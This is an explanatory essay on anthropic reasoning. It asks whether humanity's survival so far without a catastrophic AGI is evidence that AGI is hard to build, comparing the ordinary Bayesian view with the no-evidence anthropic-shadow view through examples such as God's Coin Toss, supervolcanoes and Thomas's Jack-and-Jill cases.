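# What the absence of a catastrophic AGI can show: observation selection effects, many worlds and the evolutionary record

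## The inference from "no AGI catastrophe so far" to "AGI is hard"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains, which is roughly how *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) defines human-level AI. Some people who study AI worry that an AGI could drive humans extinct. Here, a catastrophic AGI is one whose creation leaves no human observers alive.

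Researchers have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, and no AGI has wiped out humanity. It is not obvious that our survival is evidence that AGI is hard to build. The argument that it is evidence is that if AGI were easy, somebody would have built one by now and everyone would be dead. But nobody would then have been alive to observe that outcome, so we could only ever have observed survival. Philosophers have argued for decades over inferences of this kind, mostly concerning asteroids, nuclear war and the origin of intelligent life, and they still disagree.

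### Not built, hard to build, not dangerous

The observation is only that no AGI has wiped out humanity. People often restate it as "AGI has not been created", which is a different claim, because we could be alive even if an AGI existed, provided it did no great harm.

"AGI is hard to create" is a stronger claim still, because things can go unbuilt for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Perhaps few people tried, the money went elsewhere, or the necessary hardware arrived late. "AGI would not be dangerous" is about what happens after somebody builds AGI, so it can be true or false however hard AGI is to build. Someone can think AGI is both hard to create and dangerous. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives AGI a probability of only 3% to 10% over the next ten to fifteen years and suggests that humanity does not yet have the ideas it would need,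 but it is also about how to keep AGI from destroying us.

Survival bears most directly on the yearly risk of catastrophe, which is the chance that somebody builds an AGI multiplied by the chance that the AGI then kills everyone. A yearly risk of 5% could come from a 5% chance of building an AGI that is certain to be lethal, or from a 50% chance of building one that is lethal one time in ten. Fifty years without a catastrophe are equally probable in both cases. Inferring from survival that AGI is hard therefore requires a further premise, that an AGI would probably be deadly. Someone who expects AGI to be harmless should expect to survive however easy it is to build, and so can learn nothing about difficulty from having survived.

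From here on, we assume that AGI is dangerous. The inference is most interesting to people who believe this and wonder whether they can take comfort from the years that have passed without a catastrophe.

### The ordinary calculation

Suppose there are just two hypotheses. Under Easy AGI, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a catastrophic AGI. Under Hard AGI, the chance is practically zero. You start out 50% confident in each. Then 50 years pass without a catastrophe. How confident should you now be in Easy AGI?

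The standard tool is Bayes's rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. For a hypothesis A and evidence E:

Pr(A | E) = Pr(E | A) × Pr(A) / Pr(E)

Here Pr(A) is the prior, the probability you gave the hypothesis before the evidence came in. Pr(A | E) is the posterior, the probability you should give it afterwards. Pr(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Pr(E) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to 100%, so only the likelihoods change how probable the hypotheses are relative to one another. Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that evidence moves probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

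Under Easy AGI, humanity has a 95% chance of getting through any one year, so its chance of getting through fifty in a row is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. Under Hard AGI, the chance is about 100%. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior of one half gives about 0.038 for Easy AGI and 0.5 for Hard AGI. The first figure is about 7.1% of the total, so on the ordinary calculation, confidence in Easy AGI should fall from 50% to about 7.1%.

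The likelihood of 7.7% and the posterior of 7.1% are close only because the starting odds were even. Survival is 13 times as probable under Hard AGI as under Easy AGI, so anyone who accepts these likelihoods should shift their odds towards Hard AGI by a factor of 13, whatever odds they started with. Someone who began 90% confident in Easy AGI would end up at about 41%.

These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the actual risk. They assume a constant yearly risk, but the chance of building an AGI was surely not the same in 1960 as it is today. Suppose that computers were too slow for the first 45 of the 50 years, and that the 5% risk applied only to the last five. Survival would then have a probability of about 77% under Easy AGI, and the posterior for Easy AGI would be about 44%, only slightly below the prior of 50%. A lower yearly risk also weakens the inference. If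 Easy AGI meant a risk of 1% a year for all 50 years, its posterior would be about 38%. Decades without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence against a risk that is low or recent, though they are strong evidence against one that was high throughout.

A more realistic calculation would also allow for more than two hypotheses. Sandberg does this for nuclear war in *Observer selection effects*. He assumes that war has the same unknown probability each year, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. He then updates on 70 years without a nuclear war, not counting 1945. This gives an average estimate of about 1.4% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.07% to 4.1%. The same method applied to 50 years without an AGI catastrophe would give an average of about 1.9% a year.

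Both figures are above zero, as they should be. Thomas gives the example of a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. You should become confident that its chance of landing heads is close to zero. But a chance can't be below zero, so the observed frequency of heads, which is zero, is probably still slightly lower than the true chance.

Sandberg warns that his estimate for nuclear war does not account for observer selection effects. The same warning applies to the 7.1%.

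### The net and the fish

Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* opens with an example he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish from a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If your net cannot catch smaller fish, this is not evidence that the pond holds no fish much smaller than that.

Bayes's rule explains why. With a coarse net, a catch of a hundred fish is certain to contain only big ones, whether the pond is full of small fish or has none. The likelihoods are equal, so your confidence in each hypothesis should not change. With a fine net, the same catch would be very improbable in a pond full of small fish, so it would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

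Thomas points out that the angler has two pieces of evidence: the net has big holes, and the catch contains only big fish. Given the holes, the catch adds nothing. But the holes themselves might be informative. Suppose the angler knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond. Then the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. The angler could not have caught a small fish in either version, but only in the second do the net's limits depend on what is in the pond. So knowing that "I could not have observed otherwise" is not enough to determine what the evidence supports.

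The net is an instrument that filters the data, but the observer's own existence can also be a filter. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them, or because observers exist only where certain things happened. Sandberg retells a famous wartime example of an ordinary selection effect, which helps show the difference. The statistician Abraham Wald looked at bullet holes in aircraft that had come back from combat, and he advised putting armour where they showed no damage, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. The sample was biased, but people at the airfield could count the missing planes, whereas a catastrophic AGI would leave nobody to notice what was missing.

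Bostrom's own example is the evolution of intelligent life. The fact that it happened on Earth doesn't show that it happens on most planets like Earth, because every intelligent being will trace its origin to a planet where it happened, however rare that is. If we could ask all the aliens in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on their planets, they would all answer yes, and we would know no more than before about how easily it evolves.

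Bostrom attaches an important condition to this. The hypotheses that intelligent life is common and that it is rare predict our observation equally well only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under both. The existence of any observer would count against a hypothesis on which intelligent life is so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely contain none.

A character in Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* applies the same thought to AI. The character says we would die shortly after anyone published a working method for building a powerful problem-solving AI, so the fact that we have seen no such method "is not much evidence for its difficulty". If that is right, the fall from 50% to 7.1% was a mistake. Whether it is right depends in part on how people should reason about their own existence, and there are two leading proposals.

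### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two proposals with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and you are one of the people. How probable is heads? How probable is it once you discover that your room is one of the first ten?

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in a set called your reference class. That set might be all intelligent beings, all humans, or only those who share your memories. For now, it includes everyone in the rooms.

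Before you learn your room number, SSA gives heads a probability of one half. Everyone in the reference class is in your position however the coin landed, so you have no reason to depart from the coin's known chance. Then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a likelihood of only 1% if it landed tails, because only 10 of the 1,000 people would be in those rooms. The evidence therefore favours heads by a factor of 100, and your probability for heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

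The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. To apply it, you assign probabilities to the possibilities in the usual way, multiply each by the number of observers whose situation you could not tell apart from your own, and rescale so that the total is 1. Before you know your room, heads gets one half times 10 and tails gets one half times 1,000, so you should think tails 100 times as probable as heads. After you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, only ten people could be you on either outcome, so the two products are equal and the probability of heads returns to one half.

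| Principle | Probability of heads before you know your room | After you learn it is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA, with only those who know they are in the first ten rooms | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The middle row comes from a footnote in Shulman and Bostrom's paper and shows a weakness of SSA. If you count only people who have made the same discovery as you, everyone in the class shares your evidence under both outcomes, so the discovery doesn't change the probabilities. SSA does not determine which class is correct, yet in this case the choice changes the answer from 99% to 50%.

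SIA does not have this problem, provided that the reference class includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours. A larger class makes your own observations a smaller share of the whole, which counts against a populous hypothesis under SSA. Under SIA, the extra observers also make that hypothesis more probable, by a factor that exactly cancels the penalty.

Both principles have consequences that many people find hard to accept. SSA leads naturally to the doomsday argument, which Sandberg illustrates with round numbers. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If humanity spreads to the stars, the eventual total might be a billion billion, and a random human would have a one in ten million chance of being among the first 100 billion. Under SSA, our early place in the sequence is therefore enough, alone, to count heavily against a long future, just as a low room number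 counted against tails.

SIA blocks the doomsday argument, and several philosophers developed it for that purpose, but its own consequences are at least as extreme. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if you give any positive probability, on other grounds, to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA requires you to be certain that you live in one, even without astronomical evidence. They regard the choice between the two approaches as unsettled and work out the results under both.

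Both principles bear on AGI because they depend on how many observers each hypothesis implies, and Easy AGI and Hard AGI imply different numbers. Under Easy AGI, the odds are about 12 to 1 that nobody is alive after 50 years.

### Many worlds

Some physicists think that reality contains a great many histories, not only the one we observe. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, generally predicts only the probabilities of outcomes. It might give a radioactive atom a 90% chance of lasting the next hour and a 10% chance of decaying. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both happen. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* describes the observer as going off into one branch of the universe with one result, while the other results are just as real in other branches.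 The branches are called Everett branches. Quantum mechanics assigns each one a weight, its share of the whole, which plays the role that probability plays in other interpretations. The branches where the atom survives have a total weight of 0.9 and those where it decays have 0.1, so it would be wrong to give each outcome one half just because there are two. There is dispute about why weight should guide anyone's expectations when every outcome occurs.

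An argument about AGI that works only if many worlds is true depends on a disputed, minority view. The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025) reports that 36% of the more than 1,100 researchers surveyed by the journal *Nature* chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view that gives measurement a central role. Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* puts many worlds at 15%, a little behind approaches based on information (17%) and ahead of pilot-wave theory (7%). More than half of the physicists who chose Copenhagen were not very confident in their answer. Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because no test can tell most of the interpretations apart.

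The interpretation of quantum mechanics matters here because of a condition Bostrom applies to life in the cosmos. Under this condition, selection makes two hypotheses predict an observation equally well only if, on both of them, someone somewhere exists to make it. With a single history, Easy AGI fails this condition because most likely no one is left. But suppose that many worlds is true and that quantum events determine each year whether someone builds a catastrophic AGI. Then under Easy AGI, the branches that still contain people after 50 years have a total weight of about 7.7%, and the people in all of them look back on 50 years without a catastrophe.

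## The case that our survival tells us nothing

Everyone who asks how easy AGI is to build has survived so far, whether or not other branches exist. On the no-evidence view, our survival is therefore not evidence about AGI.

### Only survivors can ask

Picture two people, one in a world where Easy AGI is true and one in a world where Hard AGI is true. Each looks back on 50 years and finds no catastrophe, and neither could have found anything else. The ordinary calculation relied on the probability that humanity gets through those 50 years, which is 7.7% under Easy AGI. A defender of the no-evidence view thinks this is the wrong number for someone who is already alive and asking. What matters is the probability that a person who is around to ask will find that humanity has survived. That is 1 under either hypothesis, so Bayes's rule gives

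Pr(Easy AGI | survival) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

and confidence in Easy AGI stays where it started.

The argument is most persuasive as a general point about evidence. If one result of a test would make you less confident in a hypothesis, some other result must be able to make you more confident. Otherwise you could have lowered your confidence without running the test. Nobody can check the history of AI and find that an AGI has killed everyone, so this test has no result that could raise confidence in Easy AGI. If survival counted against Easy AGI, everyone who checked would become less confident in it, even if it were true.

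This view leaves the probability of Easy AGI at 50% and gives no reason to raise it. It also applies only to catastrophes that kill everyone. An AI disaster that killed a million people would leave many witnesses, so the absence of such disasters can be evidence in the usual way.

The two views give very different estimates of the risk we face. The chance of a catastrophe next year is the probability of Easy AGI multiplied by 5%. That is 2.5% on the no-evidence view and about 0.36% on the ordinary calculation. Over the next ten years, the figures are about 20% and 2.9%. The gap widens with time. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the next year's risk would be about 0.03% on the ordinary calculation, but it would still be 2.5% on the no-evidence view, as it would after a thousand years.

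On this view, survival can never change the estimate of risk, so the estimate depends entirely on the prior. Sandberg's method gave an average risk of 1.9% a year after 50 years without a catastrophe. If those years carry no information, the average stays at his prior's 50% a year, which nobody believes about AGI. A defender of the view can reply that the prior was silly, and that people should base their estimates on what they know about AI research instead of counting the years survived.

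### Planets that had to survive

The no-evidence view comes from work on physical disasters, where the inference from survival to safety looks even stronger. Some physicists have wondered whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay, and a particle accelerator could conceivably set it off. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees offered some reassurance by pointing out that the Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any accelerator could produce.

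Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, reject the idea that our survival so far is reassuring. Observers can only ever find that their own species has survived up to that point. Even if something sterilised the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, anyone who existed would still live on a planet that had escaped, so they think our survival does not seem to rule this out.

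Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, which is 400,000 times the average gap between catastrophes. The chance of escaping for that long would be one in a number about 174,000 digits long. The cosmos would have to be unimaginably large for anyone to exist on those odds. Bostrom attached the same condition to his example about life on other planets.

A shorter version of the paper, which Thomas quotes, adds a second condition, that intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise. This matters because if observers could appear within a few thousand years, then in a dangerous universe most of them would live on very young planets, and the Earth's great age would be surprising.

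Tegmark and Bostrom wanted to measure the danger without relying on our own survival. The most direct way is to look at objects whose destruction would not have affected us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, or turned into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Astronomers would have detected a ruined planet because it would keep its mass and still pull on the others. We could have lived to see Neptune ruined, so its survival is evidence about the danger. Stars more than 10 billion years old provide similar evidence.

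This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the destruction travels at the speed of light and we would see it only when it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that regions of space are destroyed at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. A region lasts until time t with probability e^(−t/τ), so the later a planet would form, the less likely it is to form at all. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang by this probability to get the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find. The shorter τ is, the larger the share of observers who live on planets that formed early.

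The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, an observer would have had less than a 5% chance of finding a date that late, and if it were below 1.1 billion years, less than 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that catastrophes of this kind strike at most about once in a billion years. They also assume that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

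The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the method fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If the danger is constant, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years whenever it forms, so the danger cannot be inferred from its formation date. The method works only for a catastrophe that prevents planets from forming as effectively as it destroys them. Vacuum decay is one, and it is the case for which the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper needs the formation date. In that version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent among those who spotted loopholes in the first.

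None of this bounds the risk from AGI. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that become possible only after a species develops certain technologies. We also have no equivalent of Neptune, because astronomers have not found any other civilisation that tried to build an AGI.

### Supervolcanoes and the factor of 5.5

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends the argument from vacuum decay, which would kill everyone, to disasters that people sometimes survive. Its example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000.

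Let P be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given stretch of the past, and Q the chance that humans survive it. We know that we are here. By Bayes's rule, the probability that there was an eruption, given that we are here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues consider a period of a million years in which the probability of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the probability that people survive one is Q = 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past.

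So a typical survivor looking through the geological record should expect to find eruptions in about 9% of such periods, although the true chance is 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true chance to the expected frequency, here 5.5, the overconfidence parameter. They take it to show that the actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

The effect depends heavily on how deadly the eruptions are. The table keeps P at one half and varies Q. The Q = 1/10 row is worked out in the paper, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

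| Chance of surviving an eruption (Q) | Share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their past | True chance divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1/11 | 5.5 |
| 1/100 | 1/101 | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0 | no finite value |

The last row is the relevant one for AGI, because a catastrophic AGI has Q = 0 by definition. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust an estimate drawn from history when the event would be sure to kill everyone. They criticise Hut and Rees on this ground, along with the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, which also appealed to the long survival of the solar system.

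The "anthropic shadow" in the paper's title is the set of past catastrophes that observers could not find in their own history, because those catastrophes would have prevented them from existing. Severe and recent catastrophes are the most likely to fall in this set. We can find the crater of the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, because life had time to recover and produce us. If an object 100 kilometres wide had struck within the last million years, nobody would exist to find its crater.

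Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias only in estimates that rest largely on the Earth's own record. Astronomers who count asteroids through telescopes mostly avoid it. Ćirković and colleagues mention AI only in a list of man-made risks. They concentrate on natural risks, and remark that we can generally learn little from deep history about hazards that humans create.

Survivors do find a frequency of 1 in 11, but Thomas argues that they should not then multiply it by 5.5.

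Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow. Suppose that a sterilising catastrophe has a half-life of 100 million years, meaning that it strikes half of all Earth-like planets in that time. The Earth would then have survived 45 half-lives, a chance of about 1 in 35 trillion. The near-term risk would still be small, because even the planets hit in the next 100 million years would typically have tens of millions of years left. Turchin worries more about dangers that build up over time, like the pressure in a balloon. Survivors could be close to the bursting point without any sign of it in their history, and a small, unprecedented human action could be the pin that sets off the catastrophe. Turchin's main example is runaway global warming.

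### Eurisko, and the worlds where AI stagnated

The same thought about AI appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009). The post proposed that forum members rebuild Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Eurisko invented new rules of thumb for solving problems, including rules for improving its own rules. It reportedly won a wargame championship and produced good designs for integrated circuits. Lenat never released the source code, and as far as the poster knew, nobody had ever confirmed his results.

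One commenter was glad that the code was unavailable, and warned that this approach led to AGI, but not to one that anyone could trust. Another thought there was little to fear because AI did not seem to be advancing even in small steps, and cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers that tested a complicated learning algorithm on a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom.

A third commenter in *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* had searched for later work on Eurisko and was baffled to find almost none. Somebody joked that a friendly AI in the future might be sending agents back in time to stop people from discovering the key ideas too early. Someone replied that the anthropic explanation was a better silly one, because in the worlds where AI did not stagnate, you are dead and so are not reading about it.

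The discussion then turned to a simpler version of the argument, which doesn't mention observer selection. Perhaps existing hardware was already good enough for AGI, and humanity had survived by luck because nobody had worked out how to use it. The same commenter asked how long the hardware had been powerful enough.

The plainer version is more useful because it is a claim about computers that people can investigate. It resembles Turchin's balloon, with the hardware as the growing pressure and a single insight as the pin. The question about timing also matters, because the answer determines how much luck the hypothesis requires. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of surviving is about 77% over five years but only 8% over fifty. On the no-evidence view, even fifty years without a catastrophe would be no reason to doubt the hypothesis, because only survivors could observe them.

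The anthropic remark is a weak explanation of why AI stagnated, though. Selection removes only the worlds where progress ended in catastrophe. If Eurisko's descendants had become useful and harmless engineering tools, people would have survived to read about them. So selection might explain the absence of a lethal AGI, but not a general lack of progress. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2009, and people have survived.

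Another participant called the idea silly, arguing that by the same reasoning you need not worry about any risk, since you will go on existing in whichever worlds it does not come true. But the no-evidence view is about what people can learn from past survival. It doesn't imply that they will survive in future, and next year's risk is seven times higher under this view than under the ordinary calculation.

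### Failed predictions of doom

People also apply the argument to doomsday predictions in general. Ryan Briggs had pointed out that many people have predicted the end of the world and that, as far as anyone knows, all of them were wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, answers that we can only ever see such predictions fail, because nobody would be left to credit a prophet who was right. It concludes that doomsday preachers may, for all we know, be very good at predicting.

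The blogger mentions several other replies to Briggs that do not depend on selection effects, such as that modern arguments may be better than the old ones, and that the record of religious prophecy may have little bearing on a specific technical worry about AI. These replies seem safer than the anthropic one. If the anthropic reply worked as stated, a preacher who wrongly announced the end of the world every January for 50 years would lose no credibility for those failures. A defender of the no-evidence view could still dismiss him for having no good method.

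Briggs replied in the comments that his main point about AI was that warnings about it closely resemble messianic prophecies in secular form. Selection effects have no bearing on that comparison.

Another commenter thought the argument weak for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because the scientific record shows few near misses, if any. This is a good objection where disasters come in many sizes, since a planet under heavy bombardment should show signs of many impacts that were almost lethal. The commenter then tried to defend the argument by suggesting that people in a much more dangerous environment might have a history that looked much like ours, but came to suspect that this was "too clever".

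The strongest criticism came from a commenter named Toby, who used a coin and a tile as an analogy for the apocalypse. Suppose you have a blue tile and toss a biased coin hundreds of times. If the coin ever lands heads, there is some chance that you paint the tile red. People whose tiles stay blue will have seen fewer heads, on average, than you would expect from the coin's bias. This seems to suggest that anyone with a blue tile should raise their estimate of the chance of heads.

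Raising the estimate of the chance of heads because the tile is blue would be a mistake. The coin's bias affects the tile only through the heads, so once you have counted them, you learn nothing more about the bias from the tile's colour. The advice to raise the estimate leaves out the fact that a blue tile is more likely when the chance of heads is low. Toby asked why being alive should be any different from having a blue tile.

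The blogger answered that someone in the experiment could have seen a red tile, whereas nobody can observe being dead. If you knew that an assassin killed everyone who was about to get more heads than average, and you lived, you would know that your result was biased. Toby agreed that the two cases differed but could not see why that should change the answer, and the exchange ended without an explanation.

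### Survival as background

Toby and the blogger disagree about whether being alive is a fact you can learn from, like the colour of a tile, or a precondition of learning anything. A thought experiment in another post, *No Anthropic Evidence*, helps show how much depends on the answer. Somebody tosses a coin out of your sight and loads a gun if it lands tails. You then toss your own coin repeatedly. Each time it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, and you die if the gun is loaded. You toss 1,000 heads in a row. Is the gun loaded?

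Your survival is not evidence about whether the gun is loaded, though it may feel as if it must be, since you would not be here if a loaded gun had ever gone off. A run of 1,000 heads is exactly as improbable with a loaded gun as with an empty one, so the probability that the gun is loaded stays at 50%. This reasoning does not depend on the fact that only a survivor could ask the question.

One commenter pointed out that the answer changes if you never see your tosses and know only that you have survived 1,000 rounds. The gun is then almost certainly empty, because survival is guaranteed with an empty gun and extremely unlikely with a loaded one. AGI is like this second version, since humanity's chances of lasting 50 years are very different under Easy AGI and Hard AGI. Anyone who consistently holds that survival is no evidence has to say the gun is still 50% likely to be loaded, since here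 too only survivors can ask.

The general model in Ćirković and colleagues' paper shows where the two calculations part. There are N occasions on which a disaster might happen. Each has a probability α of producing one, and each disaster has a probability β of killing everyone. The probability that people still exist after all N occasions and find no disaster in their past is

(1 − α)^N

With α at 5% and N at 50, this is 7.7%, the likelihood from the ordinary calculation. To reach the no-evidence view, you have to divide it by the probability that people still exist at all, whatever disasters they have been through, which is

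(1 − αβ)^N

If every disaster is lethal, β is 1 and the ratio of the two expressions is 1 for any α. Years without a disaster are therefore not evidence for Hard AGI over Easy AGI.

The whole difference between 7.1% and 50% comes from that division. Dividing treats your survival as background that you hold fixed before comparing the hypotheses, so your survival never counts for or against either of them. The argument that nobody could have observed a catastrophe does not justify this. You can be sure in advance of what you will find only because you already know you are alive, and the no-evidence view requires assuming that this knowledge is not itself evidence.

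## The case that our survival is ordinary evidence

On the ordinary-evidence view, your survival is evidence like any other, so the fall from 50% to 7.1% was correct. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* is the most developed defence of this view. It is about natural disasters, but its simplest example has the same structure as the question about AGI.

He starts from the principle that what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, and that it does not matter in itself whether you could easily have had different evidence. We know that nothing has wiped out life on Earth. This is more probable if such disasters are rare, so it should make us think they are rare, even though nobody could have been here to learn the opposite.

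People who believe in the anthropic shadow often compare it to survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of the group they came from. Thomas thinks the comparison can mislead, and gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David finds ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but he learns very little from this, because he went looking for centenarians and would presumably have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet, even though it would be just as true that no centenarian could have died of a heart attack at 60.

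Humanity is not exactly like either the centenarians David sought out or the young people he picked at random, so Thomas builds his own example.

### Supervolcano

In Supervolcano, the Earth has one inhabitant in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with chance P. Life survives each eruption with chance Q and otherwise ends for good. Jack is the nth Earthling, where n is large. He knows Q but not P. He learns from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that none of them was fatal. What should he think P is?

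Thomas answers that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the fraction of tosses that land heads.

A catastrophic AGI resembles the case where Q is zero and every eruption is fatal. Jack then doesn't need to look at any rocks to know that there have been no eruptions, because he knows that he is the nth Earthling. A defender of the no-evidence view concludes from this that the clean record is uninformative.

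Thomas agrees that the record adds nothing to what Jack already knew, but what Jack already knew is informative. An nth Earthling exists only if no eruption occurred at any of the n opportunities for one. If P were 5%, the chance of a 50th Earthling would be only 7.7%, and if P were zero, it would be 100%. Jack can work out the record from his place in the sequence, so his place is just as good evidence about P as the record would have been. The choice between Easy AGI and Hard AGI is the same, with years in place of generations and catastrophic AGIs in place of eruptions.

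### From a coin to a volcano

Someone might accept the point about coins and still doubt that Jack is like a person tossing one. Thomas therefore links the coin case to the volcano case through two intermediate cases, changing as little as he can each time.

He begins with Ordinary Coin. Jacob is bored at home and tosses his favourite coin n times to estimate P, its chance of landing heads. If that chance is p, the probability that a fraction f of the tosses land heads is

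n! / ((fn)! × (n − fn)!) × p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

For a given f, this is largest when p equals f, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. So enough tosses will make Jacob confident that P is close to f, whatever he thought beforehand, as long as he had not ruled out any relevant possibility.

In Barking Dog, Jacob's dog Gemma watches him. Each time the coin lands heads, she has a known chance, 1 − q, of barking. She never barks. If Jacob didn't know how many heads there were, her silence would suggest that there were few. But he has counted fn of them, and given that count, the probability that she stays silent throughout is q^(fn), whatever P is. Her silence therefore doesn't change his estimate of P. The same reasoning applies to Toby's blue tile in the exchange about failed apocalypses.

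The Martians case replaces the heads in Barking Dog with eruptions and the barks with fatal eruptions. Jill, the nth in a sequence of Martians who are in no danger of extinction, studies the Earth and finds that eruptions have occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she could have discovered a dead planet. The case differs from Barking Dog in that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, reduces the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks Jill should still estimate P as Jacob does, though he expects some readers to disagree.

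The last step is from Jill back to Jack, who could not have discovered a fatal eruption. To see whether this matters, suppose they share everything they can. Both then know how eruptions work, the value of Q, the full history of both planets, and that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The only difference left is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", which they cannot share.

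Jack can reach a different estimate from Jill only if "I am Jack" is more probable on some values of P than on others. But everything they both know leaves exactly two possibilities for who he is, Jack or Jill, whatever P is. The natural view is that these are equally likely, so learning which is true gives him no evidence about P. Some philosophers allow people more freedom in choosing their starting probabilities, and they might permit Jack to treat the two possibilities unequally. Thomas replies that they still would not have identified anything that distinguishes Jack's position from Jill's.

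Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, has to find out that there were no fatal eruptions, even though his existence depends on it. Jack knows it because he understands the set-up and knows that there is an nth Earthling. He had to learn that he was that Earthling, and for all he could have known before learning anything, he might have been Jill.

The comparison also helps answer the most persuasive argument for the no-evidence view, which was that a test that can never raise your confidence in a hypothesis should not be able to lower it. Suppose Jill starts out 50% confident in Easy AGI and watches the Earth for 50 years. She has about a 54% chance of finding people alive at the end, which should lower her confidence to 7.1%, and a 46% chance of finding them dead, which should raise it to 100%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 50%, which matches her starting confidence, as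 it should. Someone on Earth could do the same calculation at the start of the 50 years and get the same average, even though nobody on Earth would be alive to hold the higher confidence in the cases where it should rise.

### Two effects that cancel

Thomas sums up his analysis in three claims about disasters that might end all life, such as those with a 10% chance of doing so:

- (A) The long survival of life is evidence that such disasters are rare.
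- (B) Given that life has survived, the frequency of disasters in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher than that frequency.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole is evidence for a true rate close to the observed one.

He thinks believers in the anthropic shadow focus on (B) and overlook (A). His main example is Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5, which is the ratio of an eruption's true chance in each period (1/2) to the frequency that survivors would find (1/11).

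The frequency of 1/11 is correct. If Jack learned that P is 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of the periods in his record, because people are more likely to survive histories with few eruptions. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to find P. If he finds a frequency of 1/11 in a long record, he should conclude that P is about 1/11, without multiplying the frequency by 5.5.

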